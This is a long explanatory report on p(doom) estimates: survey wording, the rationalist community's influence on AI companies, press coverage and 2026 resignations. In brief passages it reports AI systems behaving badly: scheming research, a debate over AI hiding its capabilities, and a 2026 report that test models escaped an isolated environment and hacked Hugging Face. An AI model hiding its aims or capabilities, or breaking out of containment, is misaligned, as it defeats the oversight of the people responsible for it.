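AI Impacts thinks researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences the sample draws on. Those researchers see the strongest models first. Their careers and shares also depend on those models, and some of them joined because they were worried about AI. The survey doesn't show whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

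### Wording and round numbers

Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The difference can be explained by people's preference for round numbers. Few people answer 7%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half the answers are 10% or higher, and then it jumps. If 52 researchers out of 100 say 5% and the other 48 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If three of the 52 move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by just 0.15 points. The change from 2023 to 2024 is therefore better evidence of a modest rise in concern than that researchers became twice as worried.

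Some critics suspect that people say "5%" when they just mean "very unlikely". In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave one group the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

Grace replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and says it isn't clear which of the two formats gives the better answer. If thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, she would expect the researchers who had thought most about the subject to give the lowest figures, but their figures are similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher. Her first point is convincing for the median, but less so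 for the many people who answered 0% or 1%. She agrees that some of them may have meant tiny fractions of a percent.

Answers to the three wordings were also inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the median for the control wording should be no higher than for the general one. In both 2022 and 2023 it was higher, at 10% against 5%. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent, but two random samples of the same profession gave answers that can't both be right. Perhaps mentioning a specific danger made it easier to imagine. Grace argues that if researchers give at least 5% to a narrow version of the risk, they should give at least 5% to the broad version. By the same reasoning, the median for the broad version in 2022 should have been at least 10%, but it was 5%.

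Researchers' forecasts of AI progress depend on wording far more. In 2024 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job. The difference between 5% and 10% is small compared with this 56-year gap. Still, researchers who are this inconsistent about when machines will be able to do their own work may not have settled views about the end of humanity either.

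### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that half of the researchers in the 2022 survey had put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. They asked whether readers would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison was memorable, and people began using "half of AI researchers" as a slogan.

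Whether the slogan was true depended on the wording of the question. The first survey doesn't support it, since a median of 5% means that fewer than half gave 10% or more. The 2022 survey supports it for the control wording, which only some of the respondents saw, but not for the general one. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Only the control wording had a median of 10%, so the lower shares must come from the other questions. By December 2024 the evidence supported the slogan, at least for the researchers who replied, 51% of whom gave at least 10% with all the wordings combined.

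People who repeat the slogan also tend to leave out disempowerment. AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. Grace now lists the combined question among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about outcomes other than extinction. The median for literal extinction could therefore be well below 10%, but the survey can't show how far below.

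People who repeat the figure usually leave this out. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists in the 2023 survey saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. In November 2026 Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). He added "if we keep building it", a condition that isn't in the question either. Other people's "10%" can refer to something far milder. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the catastrophe considered by a panel of 272 experts could be as small as $100 billion in losses.

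Researchers have now found the same figure in language models' answers. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), they asked 241 models the question five times each. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the models' estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Estimates from the 1,321 people who answered the general wording in 2023 had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement adds little to the human answers, because the models learned from text written by people, which presumably includes many articles about these surveys.

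### Does knowing more make researchers more worried?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether researchers who know the arguments for AI risk are more worried than those who don't. If so, the survey medians might understate how worried the profession would be if more of its members knew the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he had taken part in. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship.

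Field asked people how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Every respondent knew something about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is Carlsmith's starting point, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's table.) A third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem.

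The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to think that future systems won't have their own goals, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about AI safety, and the least worried people knew least of all. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people overstate those risks.

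Field suggests that many skeptics haven't met the basic arguments, and that researchers who want to persuade them should start by explaining the concepts. But worry could equally be what leads people to learn the concepts. People who are already worried about AI read about it and pick up terms like "instrumental convergence", while someone who finds the idea of a takeover absurd has little reason to learn them. Field also found that the most worried people knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from not knowing how these systems work. And since he recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship devoted to AI risk, a handful of people who were both well-read and worried may account for part of the pattern.

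Separating these explanations requires recording people's views before and after they hear the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at Harvard, where Soares gave a talk about the book he and Yudkowsky wrote and was questioned by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher. The two organizers used AI Impacts' general wording but told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely without interference. Eighty-nine audience members answered both times. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

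So hearing the case can make newcomers more worried, as Field's explanation requires. But these newcomers had just spent an hour with an author who was there to persuade them, and few of them were AI researchers. The event also doesn't support the idea that people who know more start out more worried. Before the talk, the newcomers' estimates were about the same as the experts', though everyone there had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave only somewhat higher figures than the rest, which suggests that any link between knowledge and worry is weak.

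### Two surveys from the autumn of 2026

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024. Cybernews, an online security news site, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. They had all published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

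That is a little below the 51% in AI Impacts' survey, but the difference can't show whether researchers have become more or less worried. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction or disempowerment. Jacob Coxon's widely reported warning about human extinction when he resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier could also have pushed the answers up.

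Almost two-thirds of the researchers found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. As the main danger of the next ten years, 38% chose malicious use by people, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 28% chose effects on the economy and on who holds power. Fewer chose AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Most of these wanted to slow it, and about 16% of all respondents wanted a temporary halt. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, only 34% preferred a slower pace, but the two survey teams asked the question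 differently.

That November, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. Its definition was almost identical to AI Impacts', but it asked about the period up to 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60 and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. That view hardly shows up in AI Impacts' results. Nearly everyone who saw a question in that survey answered it, and researchers who thought the question unanswerable may have entered a number anyway.

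## How the habit entered AI companies

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people learned in September 2026 that leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction. The habit had reached AI companies over roughly the previous fifteen years, through conferences, donors, training programs and friendships that linked their staff to the rationalist community.

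### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

In 2006 Yudkowsky, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference of the institute that became MIRI. The summit ran until 2012. Its speakers included Hanson and Bostrom, but also people from outside the rationalist community, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Justin Rattner of Intel.

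In 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders. Andrew Marantz (2024) gives better evidence of a tie in *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a *New Yorker* article, where he reports that Yudkowsky helped encourage Thiel to make an early investment in DeepMind. Legg also put a number on the danger in his 2011 answer to Alexander Kruel.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Thiel and Elon Musk distrusted Google, and both put money into OpenAI, which promised to build AGI more safely. Worry about AI had become a reason to start an AI company. According to Marantz, Musk has said in smaller settings that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try to be first. Yudkowsky mocks this as a race among monkeys to grab a poisoned banana.

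Yet Yudkowsky's own writing may have encouraged the race to build AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and readers disagreed about whether he meant it as a compliment or a taunt. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the "doomer" canon with inspiring Altman to found OpenAI. Anyone convinced that superintelligence would transform the world has reason to fear it, but also reason to think that whoever builds it will matter more than anyone else alive. Yudkowsky himself began as an optimist. He told Marantz that between the ages of 16 and 20 he had expected AI to be great fun for everyone and wanted it as soon as possible.

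Émile P. Torres spent ten years in the movement before coauthoring the TESCREAL paper. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres told the podcast host Justin Hendrix (2024) that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI all emerged directly from the seven TESCREAL ideologies, and that without them almost nobody would be talking about AGI now. The ties to DeepMind support a narrower conclusion. Its founders moved in the same circles as the rationalists and took early money from one of their donors, but other people could have pursued AGI without them. Fear of AGI is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate us.

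### OpenAI, Anthropic and their donors

Paul Christiano's career shows how closely the institutions were connected. In 2014 he and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts as an offshoot of MIRI. He then worked at OpenAI for a few years and left to start a safety nonprofit that tested OpenAI's models for dangerous behavior.

Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. Marantz reports that the foundation's head was then living with Christiano and engaged to Daniela Amodei, an OpenAI employee who later cofounded Anthropic. When an employee at another organization that Open Philanthropy funded asked about its conflict-of-interest policy, people just laughed.

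In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the best-known effective altruist, invested half a billion dollars in Anthropic, shortly before his arrest for fraud. Anthropic already existed by then, so his money can't be why its founders came to worry about AI. The friendships and the OpenAI grant came earlier and are more likely causes.

That year Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and that Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. In AI, people who thought the technology might kill everyone did mix with the people building it, and some changed sides or worked for both.

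It is harder to establish how common these views are inside each company. In September 2026 NDTV quoted one commentator's impression that at least a large minority of Anthropic's staff held them, that they were less common and milder at OpenAI, and that they were not that common at DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese developers. But Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, which went to people at OpenAI and DeepMind among others, shows that the community was asking some company researchers for probabilities of disaster more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

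### Training programs and forums

Many of the most prominent researchers in alignment say that Yudkowsky's writings, including the Harry Potter novel, helped them decide to enter the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Newcomers can now follow a more organized route. The MATS program pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, and applications rose about twentyfold in three years, until it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds MATS and a similar program called ARENA. The largest of these donors, Open Philanthropy, has renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

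People move between the donors, the nonprofits and the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired others from effective altruist grantmakers and from 80,000 Hours.

Many alignment researchers publish their findings first on LessWrong, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, even professional alignment researchers must first earn the trust of existing members, which the Forum suggests doing by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A company researcher who wants to join therefore has reason to spend time on a site where people have exchanged probabilities of doom since 2009.

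Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied this system in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). Ahmed had noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix that it was tightly clustered and well placed to have influence, and that in 2022 she wanted to see what Bankman-Fried's money would do for it. She asked her coauthors why their work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but it kept growing after his fortune collapsed.

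The five researchers treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They traced where effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came from as ideas, described four mechanisms that develop and spread them, and reviewed what critics had said. The mechanisms are:

- online community-building, through forums and career advice
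- AI forecasting
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these mechanisms reinforce one another. Career advisers send people toward safety research, researchers post their papers on the forums, and forum readers take up the questions those papers raise. They include forecasting because it produces claims about the future and also helps hold the community together. On this view, a person who works out a p(doom) is estimating a risk and also taking part in a group activity that makes the group's concerns feel more real. Ahmed and her colleagues describe a community that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and they think outsiders need to understand this before evaluating the claims.

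Money also drew in people who didn't share the convictions. Ahmed mentioned computer science professors who used grants from Bankman-Fried's fund to buy out a semester of teaching and saw the money as an ordinary grant. Others, wearing effective altruist merchandise, told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

The study is descriptive and deliberately leaves out most discussion of parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers. Other academic fields also have career advisers, favorite journals and prizes, so the four mechanisms can't by themselves show that AI safety is unusually closed, but they do explain how a custom could spread. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads about superintelligence, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the forums in the evenings.

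### Alex Turner's career

In 2016, Alex Turner searched for the five best Harry Potter fan fictions and found *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which led him to LessWrong. He learned about superintelligence there in late 2017, and early the next year he switched his doctorate at Oregon State University to AI alignment.

Turner told this story in August 2026 to Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. He said LessWrong was central to his work and his worldview until about early 2023. He became one of its highest-rated users, with ten times Shapira's score. Most summers he interned in Berkeley, where he had friends and felt better understood than at his university. He later took a research post there with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

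In late 2021 Turner put the chance of doom at about 80 to 85% if people developed AGI, which he expected to take a couple of decades. He shared most of Yudkowsky's worldview. In early 2022 he got to know Quintin Pope, another researcher at Oregon State. Pope had come to Turner's alignment reading group and had been sending him long, ambitious documents, which seemed far-fetched at first. As he read on, Turner concluded that Pope had found real confusions in the usual arguments, and he began to doubt that alignment was as hard as people claimed. The two later developed shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values.

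Turner then spent two and a half years working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Despite his change of mind, he wrote in a Future of Life Institute profile that lists him at DeepMind that he expected AI to go "very wrong by default". By 2026 he thought technical alignment research had gone extremely well, but he still wouldn't call the way companies were developing AI safe. He had left LessWrong by then, and he complained that Yudkowsky hadn't acknowledged being wrong on some points about alignment.

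Turner left DeepMind for a different reason. Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He had spent months trying to prevent the deal. His essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a petition signed by about 250 colleagues and a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and plans for oversight. Although he had quit LessWrong, the essay also appeared there. In its preface, he wrote that his most cherished memories of the rationalist community are those that honor defiance in pursuit of goodness.

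Shapira's August episode gives Turner's p(doom) as 25%. On 23 October, Turner told a conference in India that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). The second figure is higher even though it covers only human extinction within ten years. Unless the 25% covered something even narrower, he had become more worried in two months or was speaking more loosely.

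The drop from 2021 also needs careful interpretation, because the earlier figure assumed that AGI would arrive. Someone who put the risk at 80% if AGI arrived, and the chance of it arriving in the period at 31%, would also report an overall risk of 25%. But Turner says he changed his mind about how hard alignment is, and most of the drop probably reflects that change.

### Dinner in Berkeley

Marantz went to several gatherings of people like Turner's Berkeley friends. Katja Grace held dinners at her West Berkeley apartment. At parties like hers, Marantz writes, guests often start a conversation by asking "What's your p(doom)?" or "What are your timelines?", meaning when the other person expects AI to reach various milestones.

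One evening in November 2023, the guests included the physicist Michael Nielsen, Android cryptographer Paul Crowley, Forecasting Research Institute head Josh Rosenberg, and a former OpenAI researcher. Crowley summed up the worry by saying that people are building machines that might become vastly smarter than they are, and that this seems pretty dangerous. Rosenberg asked whether intelligence in itself was dangerous. Grace pointed out that mice do fine alongside elephants, and Nielsen added that rabbits are smarter than myxomatosis, a viral disease that kills them.

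Crowley's p(doom) was well above 80%. The others didn't want to commit and deferred to Grace, who has surveyed thousands of researchers on the question. She could narrow her own estimate only to between 10 and 90%, and thought that anyone honest was about as confused as she was. She said even 10% would be unacceptably high. The group knew the subject well and spent more of the evening on the reasons than on the figures.

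Employees of AI companies were part of this social life. The guests at another dinner included a researcher from a big AI company. A programmer there, who had left OpenAI for a safety nonprofit, debated with a graduate student whether an AI could hide how capable it was. Nielsen also told an audience in San Francisco about a house party where he had met a senior person at a well-known AI startup whose p(doom) was 50%. He asked how anyone who believed that could keep building AI. The person replied that in the meantime they got to have a nice house and car.

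That story is secondhand, the person is anonymous, and a reporter looking for p(doom) at Grace's dinners was sure to find it. The scenes aren't evidence of how many AI company employees talk this way, but they illustrate how the question could become small talk. By 2023 even people who rejected the worry had picked up the notation. The investor Marc Andreessen, who accused an "AI risk cult" of spreading moral panic, added "p(Doom) = 0" to his profile on X.

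### Too insular?

A community whose members live together, fund one another and review one another's work may mistake agreement for evidence. The publication Transformer raises this worry about AI safety, and some insiders share it. The EA Forum post *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* has a section headed "Too insular".

In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

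Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its makers, to the ape language studies of fifty years ago. According to the paper, confirmation bias and insularity undermined those studies, and people who already fear rogue AI may likewise read too much into a model's behavior. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group who had already argued that AGI was near. If the same group also supplies many of the high p(doom) figures, a new experiment and a new estimate from its members are not independent evidence.

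Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or any other external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a test could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no matching sample from the rest of machine learning, so the result suggests that outside checks are rare in alignment research, but not that insularity is the cause.

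The community's best defense is that for years outsiders wouldn't discuss the problem. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Turner recalls that for many years Russell was the only eminent academic who took the risk seriously. Bengio told Marantz that he had known the theoretical arguments for decades, but had thought of the danger as something like an asteroid strike until he saw from ChatGPT how fast the models were improving. People who wanted to work on the problem before then had to build their own forums and find their own donors.

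This excuse is weaker now. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities, where many students want to study it. Researchers still have a practical reason to avoid journals and conferences, since even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. That is a reason to post results early, but researchers can still ask a skeptical outsider to check them afterwards.

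Members also disagree far more than would be expected in an echo chamber. Marantz gives Yudkowsky's p(doom) as 99%. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts his own at around 50% and Hanson's below 1%, after a two-hour debate that continued the one Hanson and Yudkowsky had in 2008. On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira defended the claims that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, he describes how attendees took turns disputing each claim while the audience voted on when to replace the challenger.

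A group that enforced one answer would not hold an event like that. But open argument can't correct for who takes part. Turner's estimate fell after he met Pope, and he later left LessWrong. Suppose five members of a group put p(doom) at 80% and five put it at 20%, for an average of 50%. If two of the less worried members leave, the average rises to 57.5%, although nobody has become more worried. Nobody knows how often this happens, but people who decide that AI probably won't kill everyone have less reason to keep going to conferences about it.

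## How the press, politicians and the public took up the number

Within months of OpenAI releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, journalists were asking scientists, executives and a federal regulator how likely they thought AI doom was, a question people had been asking at Berkeley parties. The rationalist community had supplied the term p(doom) and the custom of answering with a percentage, but most of the figures that reached the public came from better-known people outside it.

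### The first headlines

At the end of that March, Yudkowsky wrote an essay for *TIME* magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest models. He thought the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone would die, but he gave no percentage. Geoffrey Hinton didn't give one either when he announced on 1 May that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Yudkowsky had been giving such warnings for two decades, but newspapers found them much harder to ignore when they came from Hinton, a founder of the field.

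After Paul Christiano discussed AI risk on a podcast, the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) gave his odds that AI would take over with many or most humans dead. The same day, the *Independent* reported a 50% chance of "doom" in a headline that called him ChatGPT's creator. Both figures came from the same interview but described different outcomes. Christiano had left OpenAI well before ChatGPT appeared, although he had helped develop a training method used for it.

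Later that May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares note that the hundreds of signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign it. This helped it attract so many signatories, but it also means the list doesn't show how large they thought the risk was.

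In July 2023 the Australian broadcaster ABC published an explainer that described p(doom) as having started as a dark in-joke. Yoshua Bengio gave the broadcaster his own estimate of around 20%. Fast Company offered to show its readers how to calculate their own p(doom).

Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column, "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", followed on 6 December. Roose listed prominent people's estimates of the probability of doom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 10 to 25%. Emmett Shear, who had just spent a few days as OpenAI's interim chief executive, gave between 5 and 50%. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told Roose she put the probability at about 15%. Khan is a lawyer whose job was enforcing competition and consumer law, so her figure is little evidence about AI, but it shows that a reporter could by then ask a senior official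 for a probability of doom and get a number.

### Lists of figures and a talk show

Once enough well-known people had given estimates, the press began to report on the estimates themselves. In April 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave a range from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, then at Meta, to 99.999999%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. On the logarithmic scale Yudkowsky had recommended, the two estimates are at least 120 decibels apart. Moving one man to the other's view would take evidence at least a trillion times more likely under one view than under the other. In September 2026 Axios gave Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which looks similar but implies odds of doom ten thousand times lower.

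Lists like these combine answers to questions about different outcomes and time periods. They also tend to omit what people said about how reliable their figures were. Most lists include only the 10 to 20% from a 2025 television interview with Hinton that Fortune covered. In it, he said the chance of AI taking over was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that much. He then offered "sort of 10% to 20%", called it a wild guess, and said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk.

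Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website also collected estimates on a page of expert opinions. Emad Mostaque, a cofounder of the image-generation company Stability AI, said 50% over an undefined period. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave an estimate above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said 70% and thought anyone below about 20% was being very unreasonable. Everyone quoted on the page had signed the 2023 statement, so it left out LeCun, who had not.

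Liron Shapira has done the most to make the question routine. Shapira, who has described in an interview on another podcast how he got "Yudkowsky-pilled", hosts his own show, Doom Debates, whose guests often have no connection with the rationalist community. He plays a jingle that repeats "What's your P(Doom)?" and then waits for the guest's number. The rationalist Andrew Critch and the Toronto professor David Duvenaud both said 85%. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said 12% in August 2025, and the live streamer known as Destiny said 5% in February 2026.

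Shapira's interviews have an advantage over a newspaper list because he can ask guests what they mean and invite them back. The economist Noah Smith had given him a figure of 0.1% for total extinction. When Smith returned a couple of months later, Shapira reminded him of the figure and what "doom" had meant in that estimate. Smith said that he would have put the collapse of civilization at perhaps 1%, and that his worry had since risen because he now expected AI to go through a stage in which it resembles a genie, which he thought was more dangerous than a god. A list that included only his new figure would omit the two definitions and the reason for the change.

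By 2024 some members of the public already knew the term. That year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

### September 2025 and the Harvard event

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The title is a conditional prediction without a percentage. The next day Axios reported that Dario Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He didn't specify what that covered, and the figure was at the top of the range he had given two years earlier. Amodei is hard to place as either an insider or an outsider. He trained as a physicist and runs Anthropic, but several of the people around him in the company's early years came from effective altruism and alignment research.

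The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* used outsiders' numbers when they suited the book's case. Its page "But experts don't all agree about the risks!" cites Hinton's independent impression of more than 50%, not the lower figure he reached after allowing for other people's views. The page also names LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, as scientists who disagree. It attributes the disagreement to the immaturity of the field and advises readers to compare the arguments themselves.

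On 11 March 2026, Soares had a chance to see how those arguments affected an audience when about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising objections gathered beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

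Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was AI Impacts' general one about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies went largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. There were 129 people who answered beforehand and 113 who answered afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

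| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Range containing the median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Chose 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their answer | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The mean rose by about six points. The median seems to rise by 20 only because it moved into the next range. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

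Kestin and Soares compared two explanations of those moves. If a person who changes their answer is equally likely to go up or down, the chance of any particular pattern of 35 moves is (1/2)³⁵. If the chance of going up is 29/35, the proportion they actually observed, the same pattern is about 3,734 times likelier:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The second explanation has an unfair advantage because it was fitted to results that were already known. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the shift.

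It is much harder to know what about the evening caused the change. No comparison group heard a skeptic or spent an hour discussing the question without Soares. People who have just listened to an author argue that AI will kill them may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. The audience answered again before going home, so nobody knows what they would have said a month later. The event also attracted people who were already worried. Their average before the talk was 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered similar wording in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Part of that gap may come from the Harvard question's assumption that nobody restrains the companies, and part from two more years of progress in AI.

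### Coxon and Hubinger

In the summer of 2026, AI companies gave the public new reasons to worry. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic and Meta soon reported hacks by their own systems. More than 1,300 people working at AI companies signed an open letter that month asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In "An Alien Mind", an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill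 all humans’*.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

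Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of Coxon's post, which is less despairing than the headlines about it. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, especially after the Hugging Face attack. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability in that sentence, so someone who thought the chance was 1% could agree with it.

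Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up, he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

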